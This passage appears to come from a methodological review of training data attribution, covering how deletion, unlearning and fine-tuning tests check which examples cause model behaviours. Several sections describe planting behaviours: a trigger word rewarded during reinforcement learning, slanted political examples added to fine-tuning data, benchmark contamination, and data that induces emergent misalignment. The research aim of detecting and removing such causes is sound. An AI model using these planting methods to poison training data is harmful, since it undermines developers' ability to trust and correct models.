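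Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the same pairs reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent. Goodfire takes this as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled, and the contents of the top pairs support that view. The extra reduction adds little to that evidence, because swapping also gives the model thousands of new examples of refusing.

The largest reduction, 84 per cent, came from dropping every pair that included a response from any of four of the 20 language models that wrote the data. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove more than a third of the pairs. Because this removes far more data than deleting 30,000 pairs, the two percentages do not show which selection was more accurate.

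### Behaviours that survive deletion

Many behaviours do not depend on a small set of examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing. They ranked the examples using several methods, including EK-FAC, probes of the model's internal states and a language-model judge, then deleted the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained.

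Refusal was the only behaviour that clearly fell more after these deletions than after random deletions of the same size. About 0.2 per cent of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings", but deleting 10 per cent of the data did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid.

Most of the behaviours also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems. They suspect that the model learned the habits of an assistant before fine-tuning and that almost any fine-tuning data brings these habits out together. If so, no small subset of the data is necessary for these behaviours, and a deletion that fails to reduce them correctly reflects that. Refusal was again the exception, since training on coding problems alone did not increase it.

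For refusal, they also ran the reverse test, adding the top 25 per cent of refusal examples to the coding data, and refusal returned. Deletion tests whether a behaviour needs the examples, while adding them back tests whether they are enough to produce it. The two tests can disagree because, in a highly redundant dataset, a set of examples can be enough without being necessary.

Rosser and Lee also removed the markers for bold text from the training data, but the model used bold as often as before. This result is in doubt because a reader who attempted a quick replication reported, in a comment on their post, that removing the markers from the right data did reduce the model's use of bold.

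They used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, to check whether their methods could work at all. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

| Examples deleted by | Risky examples among the 6,000 deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
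|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal states | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than the comparison of internal states did, but deleting the examples it selected left twice as much misalignment. Unless this gap is due to chance, some risky examples mattered much more than others, so counting how many a method finds cannot replace retraining. The judge's success is also a best case, because risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading.

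*Concept Influence* (2026) also reports success at filtering out data that causes emergent misalignment, using scores based on interpretable directions inside the model. In a separate experiment on ordinary fine-tuning data, it reports that a model trained on the "safest" 5 per cent was as capable as one trained on all the data and showed much less harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour in that experiment rose with the amount of training data, so part of the improvement may have come from using less data rather than from the selection.

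### Training on the flagged documents

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested flagged documents by training models on them. Earlier work had linked emergent misalignment to features in a model's internal states that represent characters such as villains. Vetter and colleagues found features that made four open models misaligned when artificially strengthened. They then searched a million web documents and flagged those that activated these features most. Many were about villains, domination and abuse.

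For three features, the researchers fine-tuned the corresponding model on up to 1,000 of these documents. They paired each document with a suitable prompt and cleaned up its formatting, but kept the content. The highest rate of misaligned answers in any run was 4.6 per cent, and 32 per cent of the answers in that run were incoherent. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen documents gave similar results.

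GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new prompt and response inspired by each document. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 pairs inspired by flagged documents made 10.4 per cent of its answers misaligned, with fewer than 10 per cent incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents gave 4.0 per cent misaligned answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 6.3 and 3.8 per cent at the same learning rate. The random pairs went through the same rewriting, so the difference is evidence that the flagged content matters. Fine-tuning on data made to be subtly harmful had a much larger effect, giving between 17 and 35 per cent misaligned answers across the four models.

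These tests provide little evidence about where the features came from. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched a different corpus as a stand-in, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that the documents helped to form the features. The human-written documents may have done so even though they failed in these tests. A story about a villain could help a model learn during pretraining what villains are like, yet be a poor way to make a finished assistant act like one. The synthetic pairs are new supervision, like the rewritten responses in the abstention study.

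### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training examples, called rollouts, and a reward determines which of them training reinforces. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and released the set-up as BehaviorTrace. Brief supervised training first introduced a link between the nonsense words "frobnitz" and "QZXBT". Then, during reinforcement learning, some rollouts containing "QZXBT" received a bonus reward.

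To confirm that the rewarded rollouts mattered, Nautiyal removed them and retrained the model. The share of 20 test prompts for which the model produced "QZXBT" fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts did not change this share in any run. The effects are relative to the supervised warm-up. After retraining without the rewarded rollouts, the model in the first run still produced the word for about 65 per cent of the prompts.

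This deletion confirmed a cause that Nautiyal already knew, not one that an attribution method had found. In a closely matched set-up, about 40 per cent of the rollouts that the attribution methods selected were among the rewarded ones, compared with 9 per cent expected by chance. But a ranking by gradient length alone, which ignores the behaviour, did about as well. Both approaches mainly picked out the training steps in which the model had learned something, and within those steps neither was much better than chance at finding the responsible rollouts.

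When Nautiyal scored individual rollouts instead, the probability the model assigned to its own text predicted the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method did. A behaviour can therefore have a clear, removable cause in the training data that current attribution methods fail to find.

### Unlearning as a check

Researchers can avoid retraining by making the finished model unlearn the selected examples and checking whether the behaviour weakens. This has the same basic weakness as a tail-patch, because it measures how sensitive the finished model is to the examples rather than how much they contributed to the behaviour.

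The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the number of unlearning steps. Unlike ordinary training steps on an example, these tend to get larger. In the logistic model from the earlier worked example, the saturated example (10, 0) has an error of only 0.007. With a learning rate of 1, the first three steps of training against it lower the query's probability from 0.690 to 0.675, then to 0.646 and 0.536. By then the error has grown to 0.83, and the fourth step lowers the probability to 0.0003.

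Unlearning can also leave gaps in a model's knowledge of related subjects, according to work cited by Matlin and colleagues. Suppose a researcher makes a model unlearn a page about the Eiffel Tower, and it stops placing the Louvre in Paris. The page might have taught the model where the Louvre is, or the unlearning might have disrupted the model's knowledge of Paris more generally. The researcher can't tell which from that one prediction, but measuring the change on several related facts can reveal wider damage.

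Suppressed behaviour can also return. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments in which it came back after training on independent facts, which did not contain the answers the model had seemed to forget. The information must still have been in the model in some form, so unlearning did not have the same effect as removing the source would have had.

Models that never saw the data behave differently from models that have unlearned it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered text on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject. The models improved on a test of hazardous knowledge but remained noticeably worse than the baseline. It is therefore useful to follow unlearning by fine-tuning the model on related facts that do not include the answer. If the original answer quickly returns, unlearning had suppressed it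 rather than removed it, and the drop in performance after unlearning is little evidence of which examples taught it.

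## Controls, step size and repeated runs

Training on almost any text changes a model's predictions a little, so a rise in the query's probability after fine-tuning supports an attribution only if other texts would not have caused the same rise. The choice of comparison texts, the step size and the number of runs determine whether the test could count against the attribution.

### Comparison sets

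| Comparison set | False conclusion it guards against | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random training examples | These examples matter, when any further training would do the same | The ranking carries some information about the query |
| Examples matched on label, length and topic | These examples matter, when any long text on the subject would do | The method separates effective examples from ones that look alike |
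| Keyword-retrieved examples | The attribution method was necessary, when a text search would do | The method adds something to word overlap |
| Similar texts absent from training | The effect reveals where the prediction came from, when unseen texts have it too | The selected examples have more effect now, but not that they had it in training |

Fine-tuning on a random example can have a large effect. On the literary model that Berdoz and colleagues trained, a single random passage changed the likelihood of a generated passage by 43 per cent, compared with an average of 76 per cent for the passage BM25 ranked first. The effect of random passages was far smaller on their Wikipedia model, so researchers have to measure this baseline separately for each model.

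*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) compares one training step on the top 10, 20 or 50 examples with one on a random set of the same size. The score is the change in the query's log-probability per token from the top examples minus the change from the random ones. Across four language models, the scores ranged from −0.0125 to +0.0055, and ten of the twelve were negative. By the published formula, a negative score means that the top examples raised the query's probability less than random ones did. Dagli and colleagues count negative scores as successes, which would be right if the numbers are changes in loss. The sign changes with the number of examples in two of the four models, and there are no error estimates, so these results are weak evidence either way.

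One random set is too few for a comparison, because it may be unusually good or bad. With 19 random sets, the attributed set would have a one in 20 chance of beating them all if it were no better than a random set.

Controls matched to the selected examples give a stricter test than random ones. Matching on label helps because fine-tuning on any positive film review makes a classifier slightly more likely to answer "positive". Matching on length helps because long passages often have large gradients, which move the model further. Matching on the model's current loss helps too, because examples the model already predicts confidently and correctly tend to have small gradients and barely change it. But a control that nearly copies a proponent (a training example that supports the prediction) may be a proponent itself. Equal effects would then show that the two are interchangeable, rather than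 that neither matters.

On-topic texts do not always have an effect. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues found that texts producing internal states similar to the query's could seem relevant to a language-model judge, yet training on them barely raised the query's probability. Keyword search is often a stronger control. If the examples it finds have a larger effect than those chosen by attribution, the attribution is not refuted, since both sets may support the prediction, but there is no longer a reason to compute gradients.

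Texts absent from training are the hardest controls to interpret. Fine-tuning on one may affect a prediction more than fine-tuning on a real source of that prediction, because the model has already fitted the source and has more left to learn from the new text. A larger effect from an unseen text is therefore not evidence against an attribution.

In a related experiment, Dagli and colleagues deliberately contaminated a model by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text containing 100 copies of each of a set of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. AirRep, which compares learned text representations, found the copy of a leaked problem in its top ten for 90 per cent of the problems the model had memorised and 94 per cent of those it had not. Finding the matching text therefore doesn't show that the model learned from it.

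### Learning rate, steps and mixing

Dagli and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate in the *LoRIF* test of OLMo. The same rate can move a model very differently under different optimisers. A simple check is to double the learning rate, which should also double the change in the query's log-probability if the step is small enough. If it does not, the result depends partly on the step size, and a large step can make a proponent look like an opponent by damaging the model. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding can erase very small steps, which would make every example look irrelevant. Keeping the parameters in 32 bits avoids this.

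Restoring the optimiser's running averages helps researchers avoid mistaking a saturated example for an influential one. If the developers have not published these averages, researchers can rebuild them by running the optimiser on ordinary training batches with the learning rate set to zero.

Fine-tuning for several steps on only the selected examples can push the model towards their format or vocabulary. When they are mixed with ordinary training data, the other examples can counteract this shift, as they would in normal training. This helps avoid concluding that an example would matter in a real training run when it matters only in isolation. The comparison run must include the same ordinary data.

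Which of two examples raises a prediction more can depend on the number of steps. The table compares repeated steps on two proponents, both with label 1, using the logistic model with weights (0.5, 0.3) and a learning rate of 1. The query (1, 1) starts with a predicted probability of 0.690.

| Steps | Query's probability, training on (1, 0) | Query's probability, training on (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
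| 1 | 0.765 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 0.888 | 0.855 |
| 14 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

The example (1, 0) overlaps with the query twice as much as the other example does, so it has the larger effect on the query at first. But the model fits it sooner, so the training steps on it shrink sooner, and after step 14 the other example has the larger effect. Measuring only at step 1 would therefore rank the two examples in the opposite order from measuring only at step 100.

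A curve over fine-tuning steps shows the crossing, and can also show whether the query's prediction changed immediately or only after the model had begun to change in general. An immediate rise is much stronger evidence that the example supports the prediction than one that comes after many other predictions have shifted.

### Opposite directions and unrelated predictions

Signed attribution scores imply that training on proponents will raise the query's probability and training on opponents will lower it, so researchers should test both ends of the ranking. If both kinds of training raise it, the method may have found relevant texts without distinguishing those that support the prediction from those that undermine it.

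Dagli and colleagues used LoGRA, a method based on compressed gradients, to look for copies of 45 leaked problems in the training data of one of their contaminated models. It ranked 15 of the copies near the top and 12 at the bottom, among the strongest opponents. The other 18 scored close to zero. A small training step on a copy of a problem should make the problem's text more probable, so fine-tuning on the supposed opponents would probably have exposed these 12 errors. Testing only the top-ranked examples would have missed them.

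Relative to training on the comparison set, training on proponents should raise the query's probability and training on opponents should lower it. The comparison is needed because further training can lower the probability whatever the text. Suppose the query's log-probability falls by 0.02 after training on proponents, 0.10 after random examples and 0.25 after opponents. All three changes are negative, but relative to random examples, the proponents raised the log-probability by 0.08 and the opponents lowered it by 0.15.

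A change in the model's prediction for the query also means little if unrelated predictions change as much. The tail-patch score of Chang and colleagues does not account for this. The retention score in the classifier correction experiments was one remedy. For a factual query, prompts that differ from it in one respect at a time are more informative. For example, a second question about language, with a different correct answer, will show whether training on a page simply makes "English" more likely regardless of the question.

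Testing whether an effect is specific to the selected examples also requires a baseline. The contaminated models solved 82 to 90 per cent of the leaked problems and 10 to 12 per cent of the others. Dagli and colleagues compare the score on the other problems with the 12.8 per cent that the model scored before any of this training, and conclude that the effect was targeted. But training on the web text alone had lowered the score to 2.4 per cent. Compared with that model, contamination also raised accuracy on unseen problems by 7 to 9 points, so most but not all of the gain was specific to the leaked problems.

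### Chance and paired runs

One tail-patch step on one passage is almost deterministic, so repeating it from the same checkpoint gives nearly the same number. Randomness enters when researchers draw comparison sets or mix in ordinary data, and it also affects which finished model they start from.

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) tests how much a training image's measured effect varies between trained models. The researchers trained a small classifier on 150 images of handwritten digits ten times, each from a different starting point, and kept five late checkpoints from each run. For every pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the true effect were zero. The average was 0.33 for leaving the training image out and 0.25 for taking one additional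 training step on it. When they fixed the starting point and varied only the order of the data, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.039. For a larger vision transformer, the average for the additional step was 0.57 even with a fixed starting point.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs whose effects are large compared with this noise. Their method may overstate the noise, because it compares every run that used the image with every run that did not, instead of matching runs by random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. However, five checkpoints from one run resemble one another and should not count as five repetitions.

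Pairing runs by seed, as in the leave-one-out experiment on GPT2-small, removes much of the variation, because the runs in each pair differ only in the examples under test. Suppose training on proponents changes the query's log-odds, or logit, by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.42 with three seeds, while training on random examples changes it by 0.18, −0.09 and 0.29. The two ranges overlap heavily, but the differences within pairs are almost constant, at 0.12, 0.14 and 0.13.

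Even when two runs use the same seed, deleting an example from one run's dataset can shift the position of those that follow, so the runs soon train on different batches, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* points out. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by leaving the example in place and giving its loss a weight of zero. In a fine-tuning test, a comparison text can take the example's position instead.

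Even perfectly paired runs can diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on identical batches after changing as little as one weight in one copy. When they made the change early in training, the copies reliably ended up in different low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight line between them. The effect shrank quickly when they made the change later, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than untrained ones. Pairing should therefore work better for fine-tuning a pretrained model than for retraining from scratch. But more pretraining made some language models less stable, so several seeds are still necessary.

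### Influence as a change in a distribution

The further-training gold standard averages over seeds to reduce random variation between runs. The distributional view instead includes that variation in its definition of influence. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and an example's influence is the change in that distribution when the example is removed. Researchers can measure the change in the average prediction, in its spread, or in the whole distribution.

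These measures can pick different examples. In a small curve-fitting problem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs, so it changed the overall distribution more. A fine-tuning test that reports only the mean over seeds would miss this kind of effect.

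The average is still useful for practical decisions. The same paper used influence functions to identify 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that supposedly harmed an image classifier, then removed them and retrained with ten seeds. Choosing the images by their average score over ten models improved accuracy more than using each model's own scores.

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as a hypothesis test because influence scores can change from run to run. Panda and colleagues trained a small digit classifier twice, changing only the positions of two images of the same class in the data order. They report that one image's TracIn score was 9.86 in one run and 3.87 in the other.

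Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether to delete an example, trains the model, and reveals only its loss on the query. The example has a large f-influence if an observer can tell from the loss whether the example was in the training data. The observer makes a false alarm by saying the example was missing when it was present, and a miss by saying it was present when it was missing. The curve $f$ gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate.

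A curve is necessary because examples with the same average effect can differ across runs. Suppose deleting one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Both deletions raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average. Someone who will train once should probably delete the first example, but someone who will train many times and keep the best model gains more by deleting the second.

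Panda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the curve for a process with many similar small steps approaches the one for two bell curves of equal width. A single number, the distance between their centres in standard deviations, then describes it:

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $\beta$ is the miss rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The sign of $\mu$ gives the direction of the influence. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an observer detects the deletion in 26 per cent of cases if $\mu$ is 1 and 64 per cent if $\mu$ is 2.

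The same arithmetic helps to choose the number of runs, because averaging $n$ independent runs multiplies $\mu$ by $\sqrt{n}$. To detect the deletion in 80 per cent of cases at the same false-alarm rate, $\mu\sqrt{n}$ must reach about 2.5. That takes 7 runs if $\mu$ is 1 and 155 if it is 0.2, assuming the researcher already knows how the loss varies when the example is present.

Estimating $\mu$ directly could take hundreds of retrainings, so the f-INE algorithm uses a single main training run and an auxiliary model. At each of many checkpoints, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, only one of which includes the example. It subtracts the auxiliary model's signal to reduce dependence between checkpoints, then measures how well the two sets of values can be told apart.

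This is a major shortcut, because the main model trains on the example throughout and only the measured batches differ. The algorithm also uses the largest $\mu$ over all thresholds, which tends to exaggerate weak influences when there are few checkpoints.

The experiments mainly test stability and the recovery of planted data. Across random seeds, the sets of examples that f-INE selected overlapped by 0.94 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for TRAK and about 0.56 for TracIn and influence functions. But when Panda and colleagues gave 20 per cent of the digits wrong labels, f-INE was only 0.05 per cent better than TracIn at finding the mislabelled digits.

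They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on instruction data to which they had added 50 negatively slanted examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. Over three seeds, the top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the Biden examples, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models. f-INE's scores also varied much less between seeds than those from LESS.

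A stable method can still be inaccurate. BM25 gives the same ranking every time because it ignores the model. Nguyen and colleagues similarly call normalised gradient similarity overconfident, because in their experiments it was far more stable than the leave-one-out effects it is meant to predict.

### A worked design

The following design is an illustration that nobody has run. It uses OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose pretraining data are public. Dagli and colleagues studied this model with the prompt "The French Revolution began in", but the model probably gives "1789" a probability close to 1, which leaves little room for an increase. This design therefore uses a less famous fact, with the prompt "The native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema is" and the target "Dutch". If the starting probability of "Dutch" is outside 0.2 to 0.8, the researcher picks another writer.

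The attribution method ranks a fixed pool of a million passages from the training data. The test then uses seven sets of 16 passages:

- the strongest proponents
- the strongest opponents
- random passages from the pool
- passages from the pool that match the proponents in length, topic, current loss and how often they contain "Dutch"
- BM25's top results from the pool
- new passages that resemble the proponents, after a search confirms that the corpus does not contain them
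- new sentences that state the answer directly, to check that the test can detect an effect at all.

Each run lasts 32 steps. Every batch contains the 16 passages under test and 48 ordinary training passages, and the optimiser starts with its running averages restored. Each of the ten seeds determines the ordinary passages and their order, which are the same for all seven sets. Each seed also gives a new draw of the random and matched sets. A pilot on other queries finds the highest learning rate at which the effect of one step is still roughly proportional to the rate. The main runs use that rate and half of it.

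Fine-tuning on each of the seven sets with ten seeds and two learning rates takes 140 runs. Separate tail-patches on each of the 16 proponents and 16 opponents add 32 one-step runs, for a total of 172. These one-step runs show whether one or two passages account for a whole set's effect.

The researcher measures the log-odds of "Dutch" before training and after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, along with the loss on the passages under test. The researcher takes the same measurements for 40 other prompts, ten of each kind: the native languages of other Dutch writers, those of French and Polish writers, other facts about van Scheltema, and unrelated facts. For the French and Polish writers, the researcher tracks both "Dutch" and the correct answer.

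The main result, chosen in advance, is the change after 8 steps at the higher learning rate, relative to the comparison set with the same seed. A difference counts if its average is at least 0.1 and it has the predicted sign in at least nine of the ten seeds. If both signs were equally likely, that many seeds would have the predicted sign in about one in a hundred tests.

| Result | What it counts for |
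|---|---|
| Proponents beat the random and matched sets, opponents fall below both, and unrelated prompts barely move | For the claim that these passages support and oppose the prediction in the finished model |
| The same, but BM25's passages do as well as the proponents | For the claim about the passages, against the need for the attribution method |
| "Dutch" rises as much for French and Polish writers | Against support for this particular fact; the passages favour the word in general |
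| Direct statements work and the loss on the proponents was high, but the proponents are clearly within 0.1 of the matched set | Against the attribution |
| Proponents lower the log-odds relative to random passages, or opponents raise them | Against the signs of the attribution |
| The new, similar passages do as well as the proponents | Neither for nor against the proponents as the source of the answer |
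| Direct statements fail, seeds disagree, or the model already fitted the proponents almost perfectly | Neither |

If the two learning rates or neighbouring points on the curve give different verdicts, the result also counts as neither.

Using ten seeds makes the answer for this one query more reliable, but a single query can't show how often the attribution method is right. To judge the method, the researcher could test only the proponents, random passages and matched passages, at one learning rate and with two seeds. That takes six runs per query, so the same 172 runs would cover 28 queries.
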